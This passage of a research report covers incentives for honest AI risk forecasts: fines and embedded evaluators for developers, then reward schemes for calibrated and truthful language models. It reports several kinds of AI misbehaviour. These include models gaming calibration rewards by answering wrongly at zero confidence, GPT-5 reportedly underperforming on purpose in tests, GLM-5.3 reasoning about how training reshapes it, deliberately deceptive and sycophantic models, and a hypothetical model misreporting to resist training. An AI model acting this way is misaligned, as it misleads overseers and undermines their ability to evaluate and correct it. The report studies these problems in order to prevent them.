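US securities law already distinguishes insincere forecasts from mistaken ones. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about opinions in a company's share offering, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be a false statement if the speaker doesn't believe it, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. A sincere opinion can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis.

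But under a 1995 statute, investors generally can't win a suit over a listed company's forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove the speaker knew the forecast was false. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Securities law is also designed to compensate investors, so it does more to deter a developer from overstating its progress than from understating a danger that would mainly harm other people.

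For fines paid to a regulator, the arithmetic is simple. If a lie gains the developer G dollars and the regulator has a probability d of proving it, a fine F makes the lie unprofitable when

dF > G

If d is 20%, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million deters only lies worth less than $200,000. Under the AI Act, a company that gives incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which would deter lies worth up to $60 million. That is less than the $84 million at stake in the delayed-model example. It is also unclear whether a shaded probability would count as incorrect information.

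A fine for lying has a major advantage over a score, because an honest developer pays nothing whatever the outcome. But to impose the fine, someone has to find out what the developer believed. Heavy liability also encourages developers to forecast less, or in words that nobody could prove false.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company may be able to find out whether its forecasts are honest. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. It said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*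 (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The terms of review have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed an entire earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it made no redactions. For the later assessment of research speed, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important.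 Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers.

The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of evidence that the public can't see. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it shouldn't, because METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but an evaluator that values its access still has an incentive to keep the company reasonably happy.

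The EU may eventually set its own terms for embedded evaluation. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies. The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks on what grounds a company might redact a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period.

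### A workable design

The most promising design would punish a developer for reporting a forecast it doesn't believe, without rewarding or punishing it for the outcome. Suppose ten developers take part, and the AI Office appoints and pays a registrar and the evaluators inside each company.

Twice a year, the registrar asks every developer the same fourteen questions. Ten are about tests that outside evaluators will run within six months. The other four ask for the chance that the developer will have a model above a certain risk tier, defined the same way for all developers, within 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. On the same day, the evaluators privately ask 30 randomly chosen technical staff at each company the same questions, and an outside panel answers them too. The AI Office immediately receives the panel's forecasts and the averages of the developers' and the staff's answers across all ten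 companies. The registrar opens each company's forecasts after two years.

The evaluators then compare each developer's answers with its staff's answers and its planning documents. Suppose a developer believes there is a 30% chance of crossing the tier within a year but reports 24%, while its staff's average is 31%. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, an average of 30 answers has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a 7-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The gap doesn't prove shading, since managers may sincerely disagree with their staff, but it gives the evaluators a reason to investigate. If they find a board paper that uses 30%, the AI Office can fine the company, though not for a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong. Nobody can use the opened forecasts to sue over honest errors.

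Audits sometimes go wrong, so the fine has to satisfy a stricter condition. If e is the chance of wrongly convicting an honest developer, honesty pays when

(d − e)F > G

With the stake at 84 million dollars, d at 20% and e at 2%, the fine must exceed about 470 million dollars, which is above the AI Act's maximum for a company with 10 billion dollars in revenue. If the staff survey raises d to 50%, a fine of 175 million dollars is enough, which is within the maximum.

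The costs are modest by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The outside panel's cost is based on a two-year grant of $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. The wages and the registrar's budget are guesses.

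| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR's effort, twice a year at ten companies, at $400,000 per person per year | $4.2 million |
| Outside panel | Half of the two-year grant | $0.5 million |
| Staff forecasts | 30 people for three hours, twice a year at ten companies, at $300 an hour | $0.5 million |
| Registrar and tests | A guess | $2 million |

The total is a little over 7 million dollars a year. More outsiders would also see developers' plans, a disadvantage to developers that is harder to express in dollars.

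If evaluators can read everything, the developer's forecast may be redundant, because the AI Office could ask the evaluators for one instead, much as Ofgem came to rely on its own estimates of what companies should spend. That may be the right approach for questions about existing models. For future models, much depends on what the developer intends to build and how much it will spend, and the developer can change those plans after the evaluators have read them.

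The design also can't correct a mistake that the whole company sincerely believes. If managers and staff all think their models are safer than they are, the reports, the survey and the planning documents will agree. Only the outside panel might disagree, and it would have seen the least evidence.

The hardest objection to answer is that the design could make companies less honest internally. If the AI Office punishes differences between reports and internal documents, the easiest way to comply is to make the documents match the reports, or to stop writing probabilities down. Lawyers would advise managers not to put a figure on the chance of crossing a tier. Developers still need numbers to plan their spending on computing, but they can do that without estimating how dangerous the resulting model will be. The staff survey would partly make up for this, since employees can answer even if nobody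 has written anything down. But if managers stopped discussing the risks with their staff, the survey would become less informative, and the engineers who make decisions about the next model would know less than they do now.

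## Training AI systems to state their own uncertainty

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to answer questions. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score, or reward, is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. A guess gets the same reward whether it is stated confidently or with a warning, so training does not encourage the model to express doubt.

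Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that declining to answer is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, whatever the test-taker believes. Most popular benchmarks use this marking, so a developer who stops a model from guessing can lower its ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

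### Penalties for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for errors. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above t. The developer can give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

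which is positive only when p is above t. With t at 75%, an error costs 3 points. An answer that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average, and one that is 80% likely gains 0.2.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in the question, so that the same model can guess when errors matter little, as in a quiz, and decline to answer if unsure when they matter more, as when someone asks how many people a lift can carry. They tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). When the stated scheme was equivalent to deducting 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below the zero they would have got by declining every question.

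They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% under ordinary marking, but raised its average score from 0.46 to 0.55 under a stated scheme equivalent to a one-point deduction.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

A penalty shows only whether the model's confidence is above one threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for an answer and a confidence q. Its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. The reward is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

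Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the best confidence to state is the answer's actual probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

The model also chooses its answer, so it partly controls the outcome it forecasts, like a programmer who predicts a late finish and then works slowly. If the reward were the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a nonsensical answer with 0% confidence. Because RLCR also rewards correctness, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.09 on average. The answer most likely to be correct always has the highest expected reward.

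The log score doesn't have this property. If the developer adds the log score to the reward for correctness, a calibrated answer with a 60% chance of being right earns

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is better. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). The table shows average rewards for calibrated answers under four schemes.

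| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus the log score | Minus the Brier score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on purpose, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then grouped answers by stated confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group.

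With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0% of HotpotQA test questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, because it was nearly always 90–100% confident. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. On six unfamiliar tests, RLCR reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. However, a second model trained to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well as RLCR, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar tests.

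Damani and colleagues also tested the log score on a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions allowed it to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence if it was very unsure. The model trained with the log score learned to give invalid answers with 0% confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. The RLCR model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score did not fall back on invalid answers, and its accuracy was 59.5%.

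In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retested RLCR and found a larger loss of accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22, but accuracy also fell from 56.9% to 54.8%. With a version of Llama, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. Their own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises that confidence when the answer is wrong. It had lower calibration error than RLCR and lost less accuracy.

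But the reward is no longer proper, so a model can get a higher expected reward by misstating its confidence. If the reward's two extra penalties each have a weight of 0.5, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating about 54%. Because the reward favours understatement, it can still improve the calibration of an overconfident model.

Tools also affect confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model answering from memory with versions trained to use tools. Average confidence in wrong answers rose from 86% to 97% with web search on HotpotQA, and fell from 97% to 89% with a tool for running code on mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that search results are noisy but look like evidence, while running code can show that an answer is wrong.

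### When a reward cannot be hacked

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues gave general conditions for preventing confidence reward hacking. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The first condition makes honest confidence the best report. As c rises, f must never fall, g must never rise, and their slopes must satisfy

c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0

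The second condition is that a right answer with confidence near zero must get at least as much reward as a wrong one, or f(0) ≥ g(0). The average reward for a calibrated answer is c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c), and given the first condition, its slope is f(c) − g(c). An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never gets a lower average reward, as long as f(c) ≥ g(c) at every confidence level. The gap between f and g is smallest at zero, so it only needs to be checked there. If f always rises and g always falls as confidence increases, the honest report is the only best one.

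RLCR only just meets the second condition, because right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the weight on the Brier score breaks the condition, since a right answer with zero confidence then gets −1. A model would then score better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence whenever its best available answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. Replacing the Brier score with an equally weighted log score raises that threshold to about 65%.

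Tan and colleagues used these rewards to train a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

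The accuracy loss was proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. On one set of mathematics problems, both hackable rewards in the table reduced accuracy to almost zero, while on another they reduced it much less. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight on the log score to about a fifth, they found no hacking, because giving up then increases the expected reward only when the answer has about a 1% chance or less of being correct. But one reward that met all the conditions, and so removed the incentive to give up, still reduced accuracy on easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%.

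A model may learn to give up partly because it is usually overconfident when training starts. Suppose it states 90% confidence in answers that are right 30% of the time. Under RLCR it earns −0.27 on average. It would earn more by stating 30% confidence, but giving up and stating 0% is also an immediate improvement. Xuan and colleagues close this "safe failure" loophole by adding a point to the reward for every right answer. If the confidence terms keep the same weight as in RLCR, the overconfident model then earns 0.03, slightly more than the 0 it would earn by giving up.

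### Many thresholds at once

The RLCR reward is a weighted mixture of threshold penalties for wrong answers. Tan and colleagues prove that any such mixture satisfies their conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) shows which mixture gives RLCR. The paper multiplies the earlier marks by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and declining earns 0.

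Suppose the developer picks t at random between 0 and 1 and counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence is at least t. With a stated confidence of 60%, a right answer earns 0.42 on average over all thresholds, and a wrong one loses 0.18. Doubling these figures gives the RLCR rewards, 0.84 and −0.36. A stated confidence of 60% therefore works like an instruction to answer for every user whose threshold is 60% or lower. If the model overstated its confidence, it would also answer for users with higher thresholds, for whom the answer isn't worth the risk.

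He and colleagues also trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the user states. Other researchers had tried this earlier and failed because of how GRPO, a popular training algorithm, scales rewards. GRPO compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty for an error has the same effect on the model as a 1-point penalty.

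Without the division, and with changes that kept training stable, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to respond to the threshold. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% the user asked for. On obscure factual questions, even a model with 30 billion parameters missed its targets by an average of 37 points.

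### Several answers, and events in the world

A single answer with a confidence gives only part of a probability distribution. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers with a probability for each. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing blood, and the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score across the list.

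On a set of medical cases, the model's lists of three contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses. An RLCR model that answered each case three times averaged 0.65, often repeated itself, and used more than twice as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model's single answer. The reward ignores the order of the list, which may partly explain the first diagnosis's lower accuracy. On programming tasks, however, the first answer on the list was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the RLCR model's single answer.

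The method also gives no credit for near misses, so it suits diagnoses better than dates or quantities.

When a model forecasts real events, the question is fixed, so the model can't choose an answer that is certain to be wrong. A developer can therefore use the Brier score alone, provided the forecast doesn't influence the event. The developer also needs events whose outcomes are known but don't appear in the text the model has already been trained on.

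GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores causes a different problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the model's attempts forecast 60% while the other half forecast 90%. The 60% forecast has the better Brier score on average, by 0.03. But after the division, each forecast gets +1 when it beats the other and −1 when it loses. The 90% forecast wins whenever the event happens, so it averages +0.4. As in a contest with a single prize, the forecast that wins more often is rewarded, however large its losses are.

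According to He and colleagues, Bereket and Leskovec found that removing the division reduces overconfidence, and Turtel and colleagues removed it so that large forecasting errors would keep their full effect. The calibration errors reported above all come from questions that already had answers. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar tests, so good results on already answered questions are only weak evidence that a model's forecasts of the future will be well calibrated.

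### Calibration without honesty

The theory of scoring rules assumes that the reporter has a belief and wants the payment. Developers cannot assume either about a model. They don't know what it believes, and the reward makes some behaviours more common rather than giving the model money it can keep. The proof about RLCR shows which behaviour gets the highest reward, but not that training will produce it, or that the stated number comes from anything like a belief. A model might simply learn to state about 30% confidence when a question has missing paragraphs.

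Damani and colleagues found that their model usually stated similar confidences when it analysed the same answer repeatedly. On HotpotQA, its confidences in competing answers to a question added up to about 100%, as they should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar tests, they often added up to more than 100%.

A perfectly calibrated model can still withhold correct answers. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests to avoid having capabilities removed. Similarly, a model that can give the correct recipe for a dangerous chemical could give a wrong one and state 0% confidence in it. Its calibration would be perfect, but its output would look the same as that of a model that can't give the correct recipe.

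Tan and colleagues could recognise deliberate failure because they knew what the same model could do when trained for correctness alone. A developer testing a new model for dangerous knowledge may have no such comparison. The method also scores only the answer and its confidence, so it does not reward the model for volunteering relevant facts.

### Models that reason about their own training

A firm's stake in a forecast is usually money, and the nearest equivalent for a model may be how its answer affects what training turns it into. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found signs that the language model GLM-5.3 considers this effect while they were reading transcripts of standard tests for Apollo Research. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later,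 and it took this into account when choosing what to do. The tests didn't mention training, and the researchers hadn't tried to elicit the behaviour. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

A model might report dishonestly to limit how much training changes it. For example, it might give the answer its developers expect even though it believes that answer is wrong.

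That case is hypothetical. Højmark and Newman only occasionally saw GLM-5.3 reason about its training, which doesn't show that the model has a lasting stake in how training changes it. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal why it acted as it did.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", in which a model works out what kind of test it is in and what the test rewards. OpenAI has also seen elaborate metagaming in some scenarios by the end of training for capabilities, and found that it made it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

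If a model did have a stake in how training changes it, a proper scoring rule could appear to work perfectly. The model would state calibrated confidences throughout training to keep training from changing it, and might report differently afterwards. A compensation rule couldn't cancel the stake, because nobody knows its size or direction. A larger reward might not help either, since it could increase each answer's effect on the model, which the model would be trying to control.

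Højmark and Newman urge developers to search training records for this kind of reasoning, instead of testing only the finished model, and to publish what they find. The search can succeed only if the model writes its reasoning down.

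## Scoring AI answers when no correct answer is known

All the rewards in the previous section require questions whose answers the developer already knows. Such questions become scarce as models take on problems that few people can solve or check. A developer can ask a second model to judge the answers, but a model more capable than its judge can produce wrong answers that the judge finds convincing. Researchers have therefore started to adapt peer prediction to language models, so that each model's reward depends on other models' answers.

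### A weak model as the expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate model predict other models' answers. The model that earns the score is the source, and the target is another model that answered the same question. The expert, which may be much weaker than both, predicts the target's answer twice, before and after reading the source's answer. If A_s and A_t are the two answers, the source earns

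log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

where both probabilities are the expert's. Each model takes a turn as the source for every target and every expert, and its total is the sum of these scores.

Suppose the expert assigns the target's answer a probability of 20% at first and 60% after reading the source's answer. The source then scores ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If a misleading answer from the source instead lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −0.69. In the experiments, the answers were typically explanations of 300 to 1,000 words. The expert first saw both models' answers to three other questions, so it could learn how each tends to answer.

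Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score. The proof assumes that all the models share a prior, here a joint distribution over all their answers. A source's average score is then the mutual information between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and distorting an answer can't increase it.

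Subtracting the expert's first prediction removes the reward for uninformative agreement. In the restaurant example, diners who always said "high" earned more than honest ones. Under this formula they earn nothing once the expert's first prediction accounts for their habit, while honest diners earn an average of 0.015. But if the expert's predictions still assume honest diners, each "high" it reads raises its forecast from 65% to 71%, and each diner earns 0.09. The theorem therefore depends on the expert's predictions reflecting how the models actually behave.

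Models trained on different data won't share a prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still nearly an equilibrium if the answering models and the experts are both large, varied groups drawn from the same population, because a lie tailored to one member doesn't work on the whole group. The groups may have to be very large, though. Suppose each question has four options, no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, and no two priors differ by more than that factor. Their bound then requires about 1,500 answering models and 1,500 experts for 95% confidence that nobody can gain more than 0.1 per target by lying. Their training experiment used four answering models and one expert.

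### What the weak expert achieved

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them told to deceive, then answered questions from a set of about 37,000, and a 135-million-parameter model served as the expert. The damaged model recovered most of its lost accuracy after the researchers trained it to prefer the high-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Training on a judge model's marks out of ten worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

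This was a fairly easy test. The researchers fixed the pairs before training, so the model could not try out tricks and learn which ones were rewarded. Three of the four copies were also honest. The same training barely changed a Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest answers from deliberately false ones. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the answering models were over 100 times larger than the expert. They compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on an informant, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more damage.

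By the same logic, a strong expert can be a poor choice. In a test with answering models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with one of 3 billion and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, it was 0.24. Results also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

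The method can fail when at least two of four models are deceptive. In that case, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones when the expert had 7 billion parameters, but the honest models usually still scored higher when the expert was much smaller.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an honest model will outscore a liar. If the expert's probabilities follow Bayes' rule exactly, one answer helps predict a second as much as the second helps predict the first. When only two models answer, they therefore get the same score, even if one is lying. The theorem implies only that the liar would have scored at least as well by being honest. Yet in one test with two copies of a Qwen model, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. This must be because real experts differ from the ideal one in ways the theory doesn't cover.

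Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use Kong's determinant payment instead of an expert. Three different models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether an answer is correct. Over ten rounds, each model shifts its verdicts towards those that earn a higher payment, while its weights stay fixed. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the majority verdict was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative they tried. On a set of hard science questions, the figures were 87.0% and 78.0%.

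Chen and colleagues prove that the verdicts converge on honesty, assuming that the models start close to it and that their errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. They assume independence because each model works separately, but the models may still have learned the same mistake.

### Many samples from one model

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum to train a model against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. For each true-or-false question, the researchers state a user's opinion and sample 64 answers from the model, treating each answer as a separate respondent. With each answer, the model also predicts what percentage of people would say "true". The reward is the sum of the information score and the prediction score.

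Suppose the user is wrong, 60% of the samples disagree with the user and 40% agree, and the predicted split was even. Disagreeing earns an information score of ln(0.6/0.5), or +0.18, and agreeing earns ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. If 60% had agreed, the scores would be reversed. The predictions therefore have to become accurate before the reward can reliably favour honesty. In four of the five training runs that used truth serum scores, sycophancy rose before it fell.

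After training with the truth serum, SmolLM3-3B changed 4% of its answers under pressure on 100 test questions, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers ran each version of the training only once. Fine-tuning on examples with correct answers reduced changed answers to 1% and used about an eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum is useful mainly when correct answers are scarce. Three of the four other models they tried improved little or not at all on these questions.

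The table shows how other rewards affected the same model, in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers changed under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum, fixed budget | 0 | −5 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |

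When the model was trained on the information score alone, nothing kept its predictions accurate, and under the training prompt it ended up giving the same answer to every question. The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the answer. The researchers suggest that the prompt, which promises a reward for surprisingly common answers, may itself discourage agreement with the user. Another possibility is that samples that give the majority answer also tend to make better predictions.

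The robust truth serum, Witkowski and Parkes's version for small groups, failed even though it has the strongest guarantee of honesty for a group of 64. The peer truth serum, which has the weakest guarantee, worked. It gives a sample points for matching another sample's answer, and more points if the model has rarely given that answer before. If 80% of earlier answers to a question were "true", a match on "true" might score 1.25 points and a match on "false" 5.

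The researchers conjecture that this extra reward for rarer answers, which the original truth serum also gives, reduces sycophancy. They acknowledge that the robust version's rewards are noisier, because it compares each sample with only two others, and that the noise alone could explain why it failed. The prediction score is also evidence against the conjecture, since it worked without any such reward.

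The method depends on the model predicting its own answers imperfectly. If every sample predicted exactly how often the model gives each answer, no answer would be more common than predicted, and all would score zero. Training the model to make better predictions may therefore weaken its incentive to answer honestly.

### Shared mistakes

Peer prediction rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so it can't correct a belief that all the models share. Suppose three models think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and a fourth knows it is Harrisburg. Before reading any answers, an expert gives a 60% chance that a model will say Philadelphia and a 40% chance that it will say Harrisburg. The expert raises the chance of Philadelphia to 80% after reading "Philadelphia" from another model, or lowers it to 30% after reading "Harrisburg". Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, the three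 mistaken models average −0.04 per target, which is higher than the correct model's average of −0.69.

Such shared errors are common. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 25 answers per question from each of five open models. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including the surprisingly popular algorithm, and none consistently beat a single answer. The models were better at predicting each other's answers than at telling which answers were right. On one mathematics test, when several models got a question wrong, they all gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

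Shared knowledge can't fully explain why models agree. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models a random string of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models chose the same letter much more often than chance. Agreement was up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

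Voting works better when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a consensus of different models picked the correct answer from 12 candidates for 56.7% of problems from a mathematics competition. The most common answer among the candidates, which all came from one model, was correct for 36.7%.

These studies tested ways of combining answers, not training rewards, so they don't show that peer prediction training fails. But they undermine the assumption that errors are independent. That assumption is least plausible for samples from a single model, since they all depend on what that model has learned.

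### What training settles on

Training may not produce honest answers even where honesty is an equilibrium. The clearest evidence comes from a simpler reward, given to each sample that matches the majority of samples from the same model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, this reward drives the model towards whichever answer it favoured at the start, right or wrong.

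*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes how this kind of training often helps at first but later collapses. The reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, and in the extreme case the model gives the same answer to every question.

The collapse tends to happen when there are many training questions, and Ding explains why. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model favours one on half the questions and the other on the rest. Some of its parameters affect only one question, while others push every answer the same way. With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to become sure of its separate answers. Meanwhile, a small accidental push towards one answer can keep growing through the shared parameters. With three samples per question, collapse begins at roughly

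N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(0.096/F))

questions. Here δ is the size of the accidental push and λ is the strength of the shared parameters' effect. F is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the initial probability of the favoured answer, and 0.096 is the largest value F can have. With δ at 0.01 and λ at 0.1, collapse begins at about 900 questions if p is 62%, and at about 340 if p is 55%. The formula applies only if p is below about 79%, because a model that is surer than that resists the shared push. In a small network, removing the shared effect prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

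Training on majority votes can still work. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewards of this general kind, computed from a model's own outputs, improved models whose earlier training had prepared them well for the subject, such as Qwen models in mathematics and science. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether errors in the votes are related across a batch of questions, since unrelated errors can partly cancel out. According to the paper, it is not yet settled when training without correct answers works.

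The truth serum gives no reward for agreement that everyone predicted, but it can reward a model for moving toward that agreement. If 90% of samples say "true" while the predictions still average 70%, "true" earns +0.25 and "false" earns −1.10. Once all the samples agree, they all get the same reward, so the training algorithm doesn't favor any of them and the model stops changing. Two of the runs in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* ended this way. The paper proves that honest answers earn more on average than sycophantic ones in a large group, but states that this doesn't prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

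The result of training also depends on where the model starts. For true-or-false questions, a model that reverses every answer scores the same as an honest one. The researchers expect training to end at honesty because ordinary models start close to it and any mixture of the two strategies scores lower than either. A model that was already deceptive might not start close to honesty.

### From facts to probabilities

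All the successes above involve questions with a correct answer, such as true-or-false statements, school science and mathematics. None of these studies used peer prediction to train a model to report honest probabilities. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested 100 questions about future events, but they asked for yes-or-no answers, and every way they combined the answers did about as well as chance.

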